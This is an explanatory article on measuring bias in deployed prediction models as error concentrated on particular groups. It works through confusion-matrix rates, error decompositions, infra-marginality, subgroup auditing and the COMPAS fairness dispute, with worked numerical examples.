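# Bias in deployed AI systems as error concentrated on particular groups: definition, measurement and monitoring

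## What it means to say that a model's errors are biased

Companies and public bodies use AI models to pick out patients for further tests, match faces against watchlists and decide who gets a loan, and all of these models make mistakes. On one widely used definition, a model is biased when its mistakes fall disproportionately on particular groups of people. A group is any set of people who share a recorded or inferred trait such as sex, race, age, disability, language or region. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues recount in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020) that psychometricians have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests predict fairly how people will do at school or at work. The study of such bias grew into a large research field after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica and a software company argued in public over whether a tool that American courts use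 to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants.

Mitchell and colleagues call "biased" an overloaded word, which in the popular media has come to mean that a model's performance "unjustifiably differs" across disadvantaged groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, drop "unjustifiably" and define a biased model in nearly the same way, as one that performs substantively differently for some groups than for others. Under their definition, an evaluator can call a model biased before deciding whether the gap has a good reason, so two people who disagree about fairness can still agree on the size of the gap.

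### Scores, thresholds and four possible results

Most of these models produce a score rather than a yes or no answer. The score is usually an estimate of the probability that a person has some outcome. The organisation picks a threshold, and the system flags, matches or selects everyone who scores above it. For example, a hospital might use a model to estimate each patient's chance of having a disease, and refer everyone above the threshold for a further examination. Each patient either has the disease or does not, and the system either flags them or does not, so there are four possible results. For 10,000 patients, the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented).

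| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 900 true positives | 400 false positives | 1,300 |
| System does not flag | 100 false negatives | 8,600 true negatives | 8,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The system errs on 500 of 10,000 people, an error rate of 5%. The other basic rates come from the same table, but their denominators differ. The base rate is the share of all people who have the outcome, here the disease (1,000 of 10,000, or 10%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the system flags (400 of 9,000, or 4.4%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom it fails to flag (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease (900 of 1,300, or 69%).

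Calibration is a property of the score before anyone sets a threshold. If 400 patients have a score of 30% and about 120 of them turn out to be ill, the score is calibrated at that point. If 200 turn out to be ill, the score is too low.

People often mix up the denominators, including those who write about this professionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone the algorithm predicts to have the trait. That quantity is usually called the false discovery rate. In the hospital, it is 400 of 1,300, or 31%, about seven times the false positive rate of 4.4%. Anyone comparing two audits should check which rate each auditor computed.

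The hospital chooses the threshold, and a different threshold produces different errors from the same model. If the hospital raises it, fewer healthy patients undergo a needless examination, but more sick patients go home undiagnosed.

### Three things people call bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic deviation from the truth. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), Special Publication 1270 of the US standards institute NIST, contrasts it with random error, which can distort a single result but averages out over many. Bias in this sense can be harmless. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (TR 24027), gives the example of a self-driving car that systematically mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which does no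 harm provided the car avoids both equally well.

In everyday speech, bias means prejudice, whether in a person or in an institution's practices. A recruiter who marks down women's applications is biased in this sense, regardless of how many women make the final shortlist.

Error concentrated on a group is distinct from both prejudice and statistical bias. It can arise without anyone being prejudiced. It can also arise in a model with no statistical bias overall, if the model overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for another by amounts that cancel out. Prejudice can also exist without showing up in the error rates. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers of pretrial risk tools often measure crime by re-arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that prejudice affects the label, the recorded outcome used to judge whether a prediction is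 right, and a model that reproduces it will look accurate.

Emory and Grossman's *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) seems to overstate how closely discriminatory and statistical bias are linked. They write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, though the reverse does not hold. Mitchell and colleagues imagine data that measure crime perfectly. Such data would have no statistical bias but would still be biased in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect social conditions, including how a society defines crime.

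The official definitions instead classify bias by its source. Schwartz and colleagues name three categories. Systemic bias comes from the "procedures and practices of particular institutions" that favour some social groups and disadvantage others, and it requires no conscious prejudice, only a majority following existing rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from "errors that result when the sample is not representative of the population". Human bias consists of "systematic errors in human thought", by which they mean mental shortcuts more than ill will. Any of these can produce an error gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of the same kind of error, but none of them is the gap itself.

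ISO/IEC define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". This definition is very broad. Treatment includes perception and prediction, so every classifier is biased, because sorting things into classes means treating them differently. ISO/IEC use "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of a system and "unfairness" for its effects on people. They say that a system that performs less well for some people than for others has "unfair quality of service". Newspapers would call such a system biased, but the international standard would call it unfair, possibly as a result of biased data.

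Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, try to unify these uses by defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard. A model can fail to match the world (an error bias), treat groups differently (an inequality bias) or depart from an ideal way of reasoning (a process bias). They conclude that anyone who calls a system biased should name the standard it violates and explain whether violating it is bad in that setting, and this advice is perhaps more useful than the unification. For concentrated error, the standard is that each group should bear errors in proportion to its size.

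### Ten thousand people, five hundred errors

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 patients fall into two groups. Group A has 8,000 people and 300 of the errors, a rate of 3.75%. Group B has 2,000 people and 200 of the errors, a rate of 10%. The overall rate is 5%, which is not close to the rate for B and is higher than the rate for A. Error is concentrated on B because B makes up 20% of the patients but has 40% of the errors.

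The system is wrong for 3.75% of patients in A and 10% of patients in B. How large this gap seems depends on the measure. The difference is 6.25 percentage points, which may sound modest, but the ratio is 2.67, so a patient in B is more than two and a half times as likely to get a wrong result. The worst-group rate, 10%, does not compare the groups. The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. The system is right for 96.25% of A and 90% of B, a ratio of only 1.07.

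These measures can also rank systems in different orders. The comparison below covers the hospital's system and three others, all applied to the same groups of 8,000 and 2,000 people.

| System | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Difference | Ratio | Worst-group rate | B's share of errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | 3.75% | 10% | 6.25 points | 2.67 | 10% | 40% | 500 |
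| Rarely wrong | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5 points | 2.67 | 0.8% | 40% | 40 |
| Often wrong | 30% | 36.25% | 6.25 points | 1.21 | 36.25% | 23% | 3,125 |
| Evenly wrong | 10% | 10% | none | 1 | 10% | 20% | 1,000 |

The system that is rarely wrong is as biased as the hospital's if bias is measured by the ratio of error rates, although group B would be far better off with it. Measuring the difference instead makes the hospital's system look no better than one that fails a third of the time. A buyer who insisted on no gap would choose the system that is equally wrong about both groups, which makes 500 more mistakes about group A without reducing mistakes about group B. For most purposes, it seems sensible to report both groups' error rates and the counts behind them, and to treat any single summary as shorthand.

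When errors are compared across more than two groups, there are more ways to summarise the differences. Lum and colleagues collected the measures used in research papers and software tools: the gap between the best and worst group, the ratio of the two, the largest deviation from the average across groups, the mean deviation, and an index that economists use for inequality. They also added the variance. Measures based only on the best and worst groups ignore the groups in between. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports several measures rather than one for the false match rate, which is how often a face recognition system wrongly accepts two different people as the same person. It lists the best and worst rates across regions, age groups and sexes, the ratio of worst to best, the ratio of the worst to two kinds of average, and a Gini coefficient.

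All of these summaries are less reliable when groups are small, because each observed error rate is an estimate and chance alone makes estimates differ. Lum and colleagues show that the expected variance between groups' observed rates equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of those rates. The observed variance is therefore biased in the statistical sense, meaning that it is too high on average. Suppose ten groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of exactly 5%. The sampling variance of each rate is 0.05 × 0.95 / 50, or 0.00095, so the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points even though the groups' true rates are identical.

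The problem is worst for intersectional groups, defined by two or more traits, such as Black women. In a standard benchmark of income records, Lum and colleagues found some combinations of race and gender with fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band with just one person. On real data, their corrected estimate removed a disparity that the usual methods had reported as statistically significant. Dropping small groups from the analysis avoids the problem but may exclude the people the analysis was meant to protect.

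One response is to build a significance test into the definition. The 2020 paper *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* counts a group bias as present only if a performance measure differs between groups by a statistically significant amount. This guards against chance, but it makes the answer depend on sample size. Three errors among 80 people and two among 20 give the same rates as the hospital's groups, 3.75% and 10%, but the difference would not be significant on any ordinary test. A difference between 5.0% and 5.2% easily would be if a million people were involved. Significance is evidence that a gap is real, but whether the gap is large enough to matter is a separate judgement.

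### Which kind of error

The most serious weakness in the figures above is that they count all 500 errors alike. Suppose the base rate is 10% in both groups, so that 800 people in A and 200 in B have the disease. Group A's 300 errors are 220 false positives and 80 false negatives. Group B's 200 errors could be split between the two types in many ways, and every row for B in this table has the same overall error rate of 10%.

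| | False positives | False negatives | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 220 of 7,200 | 80 of 800 | 3.1% | 10% |
| Group B, mostly false alarms | 180 of 1,800 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 10% |
| Group B, mostly misses | 55 of 1,800 | 145 of 200 | 3.1% | 72.5% |
| Group B, no one flagged | 0 of 1,800 | 200 of 200 | 0% | 100% |

In the false-alarm case, which matches the hospital's table of counts, sick patients are equally likely to get a referral in both groups, and the whole gap consists of healthy people having unnecessary examinations. In the case of mostly misses, healthy people fare equally well in both groups, but the system sends home nearly three quarters of B's sick patients. If the system flags no one in B, it misses every sick patient in that group, and the error gap is still 6.25 points. Precision does not distinguish the false-alarm case from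 the case of mostly misses either, because half of the people flagged in B are ill in both.

Which row is worst depends on the use. In a hospital, it is the one where nobody in B gets a referral. If the same system looked for benefit fraud, a false positive would put an honest claimant under investigation, while a false negative would cost the agency money and leave the claimant alone, so false positives would be worse for members of B. Mitchell and colleagues note that comparing overall accuracy makes sense when the two kinds of error are equally bad, which is rare. The harm from one kind of error also varies from person to person. They give the example of refusing a loan to someone who wants it for education and to someone who wants a similar sum for a holiday home.

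Equal overall error rates can also hide differences in the kinds of errors made about each group. ProPublica, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that the American court tool was wrong about Black and white defendants almost equally often, "but in very different ways". The tool more often mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk.

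### What the definition leaves out

A model can have no error gap and still do harm. It may accurately predict the wrong thing because someone gave it a bad goal. It may also assess everyone correctly and still be part of unequal treatment if it is applied to one group far more often. Mitchell and colleagues note that checking the people a model assesses can miss unfairness in how those people were selected, as when police target a minority for arrest. ISO/IEC add the case of a policy that rejects every candidate, which treats everyone the same but is unfair to all the qualified ones. Their list of harms also includes stereotyping and denigration, which have no error rate in the ordinary sense.

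Some writers want a wider definition of bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that treating bias as deviation from the truth ignores both the discriminatory effect of errors and the social conditions that lead to them. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, counts unjust or disparate outcomes as bias, as well as disparate performance. The objection is fair, but a wider definition is harder to check, because showing that an outcome is unjust first requires an argument about justice, while an error gap can be computed from a table of counts.

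Schwartz and colleagues warn that testing whether groups perform equally well may fail to detect what American disability law calls "screen out", where a person does badly on an assessment because of a disability and loses a job opportunity as a result. Two people with the same diagnosis may need quite different adjustments to the same test, so closing the gap between the group averages would not guarantee either of them a fair chance at the job.

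## Theory: why every model errs and why the errors are uneven

Two patients can have the same age, blood pressure and test results, yet one has a disease and the other does not. A model that has only those records must give both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them whatever the threshold. This kind of error occurs because the recorded data do not determine the outcome. A model can also err because its developers had too few examples from a group, because they chose a type of model that fits the majority better than the minority, or because the labels are wrong or missing. Any of these causes can affect one group more than another.

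### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into three parts. The main prediction for a person is the majority vote of many models of the same kind, if each were trained on a new random sample of the same size. The optimal prediction is whichever outcome is more likely given everything on record about that person.

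| Part | What it measures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the optimal prediction makes | Record more about each person |
| Bias | Errors that arise because the main prediction differs from the optimal one | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | Errors that arise because a single model differs from the main prediction | Collect more training examples |

"Bias" has its statistical meaning here and is not the error gap. A group's expected error rate is the sum of the three parts, so the gap between two groups is:

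gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

Take the hospital model that errs on 3.75% of patients in group A and 10% in group B. The noise, bias and variance might be 3, 0.25 and 0.5 points for A, and 5, 1 and 4 points for B. Variance would then account for 3.5 points of the 6.25-point gap, bias for 0.75 and noise for 2. More examples would be the obvious first step. The differences can also cancel, so two groups with equal error rates may still suffer avoidable errors of different kinds. (For yes-or-no predictions, variance can even lower the error rate, because where the main prediction is wrong, a model that departs from it is right.)

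Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless its developers obtain new information or add bias or variance. Adding bias or variance makes predictions worse than they need to be, usually for the group that is easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 32,561 census records, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The false negative rate was 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, and the false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. Extending the fitted curves, they estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, gaps of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives would remain, so more data would barely narrow the gap in false positives. Among managers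 and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, perhaps because the recorded variables explain male managers' pay better. If so, finer job categories might help.

### Too few examples

A model does not always do worst on the groups it has seen least. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at one hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though they died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%).

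Adding training examples from a group on which a model performs poorly does not always improve its performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on eleven versions of each dataset, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any of them, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's initial performance on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit. The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups was a better predictor.

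This does not contradict the census result, because Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole training set, whereas in the later experiments each image added from one group replaced an image from the other. But the later experiments do show that when a supplier reports having "balanced the data", a buyer still needs the group's error rates before and after, because the report describes only what went into training.

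### One formula for everyone

Suppose that a high blood-test reading signals disease in group A, while in group B both very high and very low readings do. A model that can only fit a straight line to the data will follow group A's pattern if most of the patients are from A. The resulting error in group B is bias in the sense of the decomposition, because a straight line can't fit group B's pattern however many patients are added.

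Leaving out a variable can have a similar effect. COMPAS, the American court tool that ProPublica investigated, scored men and women without regard to sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five. A judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would therefore have been too harsh on women.

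Fitting a separate model to each group is one solution, but it leaves each model with fewer examples. When Chen and colleagues tried it on their data, error rates rose for every group.

### Wrong and missing labels

The decomposition takes the labels as given, and Chen and colleagues put historical bias in labels outside their scope. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report what happens when the labels are wrong for one group. For each of eleven combinations of medical image collection and patient trait, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, as if doctors had missed the disease. They then tested the resulting models on correct labels.

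The damage depended on how easily a model could distinguish the groups in the images. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the groups were hard to distinguish, as with sex in retinal photographs, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. Where the model could easily distinguish them, as with sex in chest X-rays, it could learn a separate rule for the mislabelled group and reproduce the missed diagnoses. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that trace outlines in images. Outside an experiment, an organisation usually has only the wrong labels to test against.

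Missing records can do similar harm. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) simulated a dataset that kept 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. Among people in the records whose true risk is 50%, the share with the outcome is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 38%, in the first group and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.8), or 24%, in the second. A model that fits these records perfectly will underestimate everyone's risk, and the second group's by more. Testing it on further records from the same source would not reveal the problem.

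### The best possible model

Now suppose that the labels are right, the data are unlimited and the model is optimal. A person's "true risk" is the share of people with the same recorded information who turn out to have the outcome. In group A, half the people have a true risk of 10% and half have 90%. In group B, half have 40% and half have 60%. The model scores everyone at their true risk, so it is perfectly calibrated, and the system flags everyone above 50%. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are as follows.

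| Group and score | People | Have the outcome | Decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10% | 500 | 50 | Not flagged | 50 missed |
| A, 90% | 500 | 450 | Flagged | 50 wrongly flagged |
| B, 40% | 500 | 200 | Not flagged | 200 missed |
| B, 60% | 500 | 300 | Flagged | 200 wrongly flagged |

The system errs on 10% of A and 40% of B, and its false positive and false negative rates in each group match these figures. The gap is entirely due to noise. Both groups have a base rate of 50%, so the gap does not depend on the difference in base rates that drives the well-known impossibility theorems. The only way to close it without new information is to make the model worse for A, for example by reversing 37.5% of A's decisions at random. That would add 300 errors in A and prevent none in B.

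Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the margin, meaning whether borderline people in both groups face the same standard. In the example they do, because the threshold is 50% for everyone. But error rates average over everyone on each side of the threshold, however far from it, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

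The Broward County data show how large the effect can be. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for violent offences and 12% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own risk model and applied one threshold, 25%, to everyone. Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate, although the model ranked them by risk slightly better than it ranked white defendants. The measure of ranking was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Equalising the false positive rates in the least costly way would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its next sentence, about white defendants facing too strict a threshold, makes clear.)

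*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, the more accurate a classifier is for a group, the less infra-marginality there is in that group. A model that made no errors would have no gap in error rates between groups.

### When to expect equal performance

If error rates can differ between groups without a fault in the model, an evaluator needs a way to tell which gaps to expect. Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. Each graph connects a person's recorded characteristics, the outcome and the group, and represents a different way in which groups can differ. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of these graphs, but several imply that a narrower comparison should show no gap.

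| How the groups differ | Example | Who should fare equally under an optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Different characteristics, which carry the same risk (covariate shift) | One group is older, and age raises risk equally in both | People with the same characteristics, or with the same score |
| Same characteristics, which carry different risks (outcome shift) | One group has had more exposure to an unrecorded pollutant | People with the same score, if the model uses group membership |
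| The outcome is commoner in one group but looks the same (label shift) | A disease is commoner in one group and looks identical on a scan | People with the same true outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
| The outcome is equally common but looks different (presentation shift) | A disease causes different symptoms in men and women | People with the same score, if the model uses group membership |

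We can reasonably expect equal false positive and false negative rates across groups only under label shift, and only from a model that ignores group membership. But under label shift, giving the model group membership as an input generally makes its predictions more accurate, and doing so would also create a gap in error rates between groups.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison alongside the ordinary disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance group by group. Suppose group B is older than the hospital's patients overall and has a higher error rate. The evaluator gives older patients more weight until the age profile of the whole patient population matches B's, then recalculates the overall error rate. If it equals B's rate, the difference in age accounts for B's extra errors. If B still does worse, something besides age contributes. The evaluator can also match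 on the full set of characteristics, the true outcome or the score instead of age.

In simulations with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each kind of difference, the results generally matched the theory. Pfohl and colleagues then turned to Californian census records, for which nobody knows the true causal graph, and compared six racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. For income predictions, people's recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance, and giving the model each person's group as an input helped only a little. For predictions of enrolment in public health insurance, the characteristics generally did not explain the differences, and adding the group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. A gap of the same size would therefore call for different responses in the two tasks.

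The check has serious limits. Passing it does not show that a model is any good, because under covariate shift a very poor model that ignores group membership passes the comparison on characteristics just as the optimal one does. If the groups barely overlap in their characteristics, the comparison attributes almost any gap to those characteristics, because few people outside the group resemble its members. The evaluator also has to choose a causal graph, and Jones and Glocker note that opposing causal models can fit the same dataset equally well. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arose and an ethical judgement about which influences on the outcome are fair.

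### Which groups count

The definition of concentrated error doesn't restrict what counts as a group, and without a restriction every imperfect model is biased. For example, the 500 patients whom the hospital's system misjudges form a group with an error rate of 100%. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and conclude that nobody can demand equal treatment for every possible subset. An evaluator therefore has to choose the groups before looking at the errors.

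Audits usually compare a short list of groups, such as the sexes and a few racial groups. Kearns and colleagues show how this can miss bias. If a population is made up equally of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a system selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else, it selects half of each sex and half of each racial group. Separate audits by sex and by race would find nothing wrong, although the system rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

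Their solution lies between a short list and every possible subset. The evaluator chooses a large family of groups that simple rules can describe, such as all combinations of race, sex, age band and disability, and checks all of them. For false positives, the test for each group is:

(share of all people who are in the group and lack the outcome) × (difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate) ≤ a chosen limit

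The first factor keeps chance errors in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it also gives the least protection to people in small intersectional groups, whom the method was partly designed to protect. With a limit of 0.01, a group whose members without the outcome make up 10% of the population can pass with a false positive rate up to 10 percentage points above the average. If those members make up 1% of the population, the group passes whatever its false positive rate.

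Checking so many groups is also hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can be sure of finding every violation for some simple families of groups, though ordinary learning algorithms often work in practice. The researchers tested an approach in which one algorithm repeatedly looked for the group with the worst violation and another adjusted the model in response. The models predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, with groups defined by 18 measures, mostly related to race. Their error rates ranged from about 21% with no measured violation to about 12% with a violation of 0.025, while predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong about 30% of the time. These figures come from the training data, so they show that the method runs, but not how well it would work on new communities.

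*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) applies the same idea to scores. Its standard, multicalibration, requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a large family of overlapping groups. The family may include any group that an efficient procedure can identify, whether or not a sensitive trait defines it. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) also describes a weaker standard, multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average score in each group be close to the share of the group who have the outcome. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) shows how much the choice of family matters. Software that searched for badly served groups found larger gaps than comparisons by recorded traits had shown.

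### "Every model has an error pattern, so a gap is no fault"

Every imperfect model does worse on some group, and even an optimal one can do worse on groups that matter, so a gap alone does not prove that anyone made a mistake. But the theory does not show that the particular gap in a biased system is inevitable. In the census experiment, 40% of one gap disappeared with more data.

Several researchers have tried to separate avoidable error from the rest. Wang, Gao and He (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, distinguish discrimination inherent in the data from discrimination resulting from developers' decisions. They found existing corrections effective against the second kind on standard datasets. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) proposes equalising only the errors that come from the model's limitations and leaving the irreducible ones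 alone. This seems right in principle but is difficult to apply. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that the best possible classifier is typically unavailable, and without it researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. For the same reason, someone defending a system can rarely show that a gap between groups is all noise.

Noise also depends on what the organisation chose to record. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, so it scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

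The same thing could explain the example of groups A and B. Suppose that everyone in B has a risk of either 10% or 90%, just as in A, but the organisation never collected the information that separates them. Pooling five people at 10% with three at 90% gives an average risk of 40%, and pooling three at 10% with five at 90% gives 60%. The scores for B are still perfectly calibrated and the model is optimal for the data it has, but the 40% error rate results from a decision about what to measure. A multicalibration test would detect this if its family of groups included the low-risk people within B, which is possible only if someone had recorded what distinguishes them.

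A system can also be faulty without showing a gap between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel degraded their predictions for Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

Where a gap is irreducible, the organisation still decides whether to act on the predictions. If nothing can bring the error rate for group B below 40%, a hospital could use the model for group A and send everyone in group B to a doctor.

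## Theory: which kinds of equal error can hold together

An organisation that wants one system to treat groups equally could equalise any of several rates. It could flag the same share of each group, miss the same share of the people in each group who have the outcome, or make a flag equally likely to be right in every group. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved that when base rates differ between groups, almost no system that makes mistakes can achieve certain combinations of these equalities. Their main example was COMPAS, a tool used in American courts.

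### How both sides of the COMPAS dispute were right

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) gives the resulting counts, from which the rates can be calculated.

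| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk label. In *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe (now equivant), "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument was that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. A higher-risk label was right about 60% of the time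 for either group, and Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both sets of claims on the same data.

The two sides divided the same false positives by different totals. The 805 Black defendants wrongly labeled higher-risk were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of all Black defendants labeled higher-risk. For white defendants, the shares were 23% and 41%, so the tool was slightly worse for them on the second measure.

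The gap in error rates didn't depend on where ProPublica set the threshold. When it counted only scores of 8 and above as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

### What each criterion requires

Each of these kinds of equality has a name. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and Chouldechova called equal precision "predictive parity".

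| Criterion | What it requires | What people gain if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The system selects the same share of each group | Each group gets loans or jobs in proportion to its applicants |
| Equalized odds | Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates | People with the same true outcome have the same chance of a correct decision, whatever their group |
| Equal opportunity | Equal error rates among people with the favourable outcome only | People who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one |
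| Predictive parity | Equal precision | A judge or lender can trust a flag equally for every group |
| Calibration within groups | In every group, the share of people with the outcome matches the score | A doctor can read a score of 30% as a 30% chance for any patient |
| Worst-group (minimax) error | The highest error rate of any group is as low as possible | The group that the system serves worst gets the lowest error rate it can |

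Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of people's actual outcomes. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing creditworthy applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another. If repayment rates differed between groups, it would also prevent a lender from using a perfect prediction of who will repay. Chouldechova finds demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

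Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction. Hardt and colleagues argue that the requirement also gives a lender a reason to collect better information when it knows too little about one group to predict well. The lender can't simply use its accurate predictions for the other group and accept poor ones for this group, so it bears the cost of predicting poorly.

Equal opportunity requires equal error rates across groups among people whose outcome earns them the better treatment. In lending, these are the people who would repay. In court, they are the people who would not reoffend, so the criterion would require equal false positive rates, and COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Some writers define equal opportunity simply as equal false negative rates. In court, that would instead equalize how often people who go on to reoffend are labelled low risk, which no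 defendant has reason to want.

A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. Suppose a system flags everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the people it flags all have a predicted risk of 90% in one group and 60% in another. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, a flag is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

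### Why different base rates force a gap

Chouldechova's result follows from counting the people in a group. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value). As shares of the whole group, the true positives are p × (1 − FNR) and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of precision, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore:

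(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the last two factors are equal, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose precision is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

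| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An organisation could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping precision at 80%, but it would have to miss 80% of the people in that group who have the outcome. Or it could hold the false positive rate at 5% and the false negative rate at 20% in both groups, in which case precision would be 94% in the first group and 80% in the second.

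If white defendants in Broward County had faced the same error rates as Black defendants, only 51% of their higher-risk labels would have been correct, compared with 63% for Black defendants, because white defendants reoffended at a lower rate. Critics could then have complained that Northpointe's labels were unreliable for white people.

The only exception besides equal base rates is a system that never flags anyone wrongly. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so its false negative rates can also be equal. It could still miss 20% of the people with the outcome in each group.

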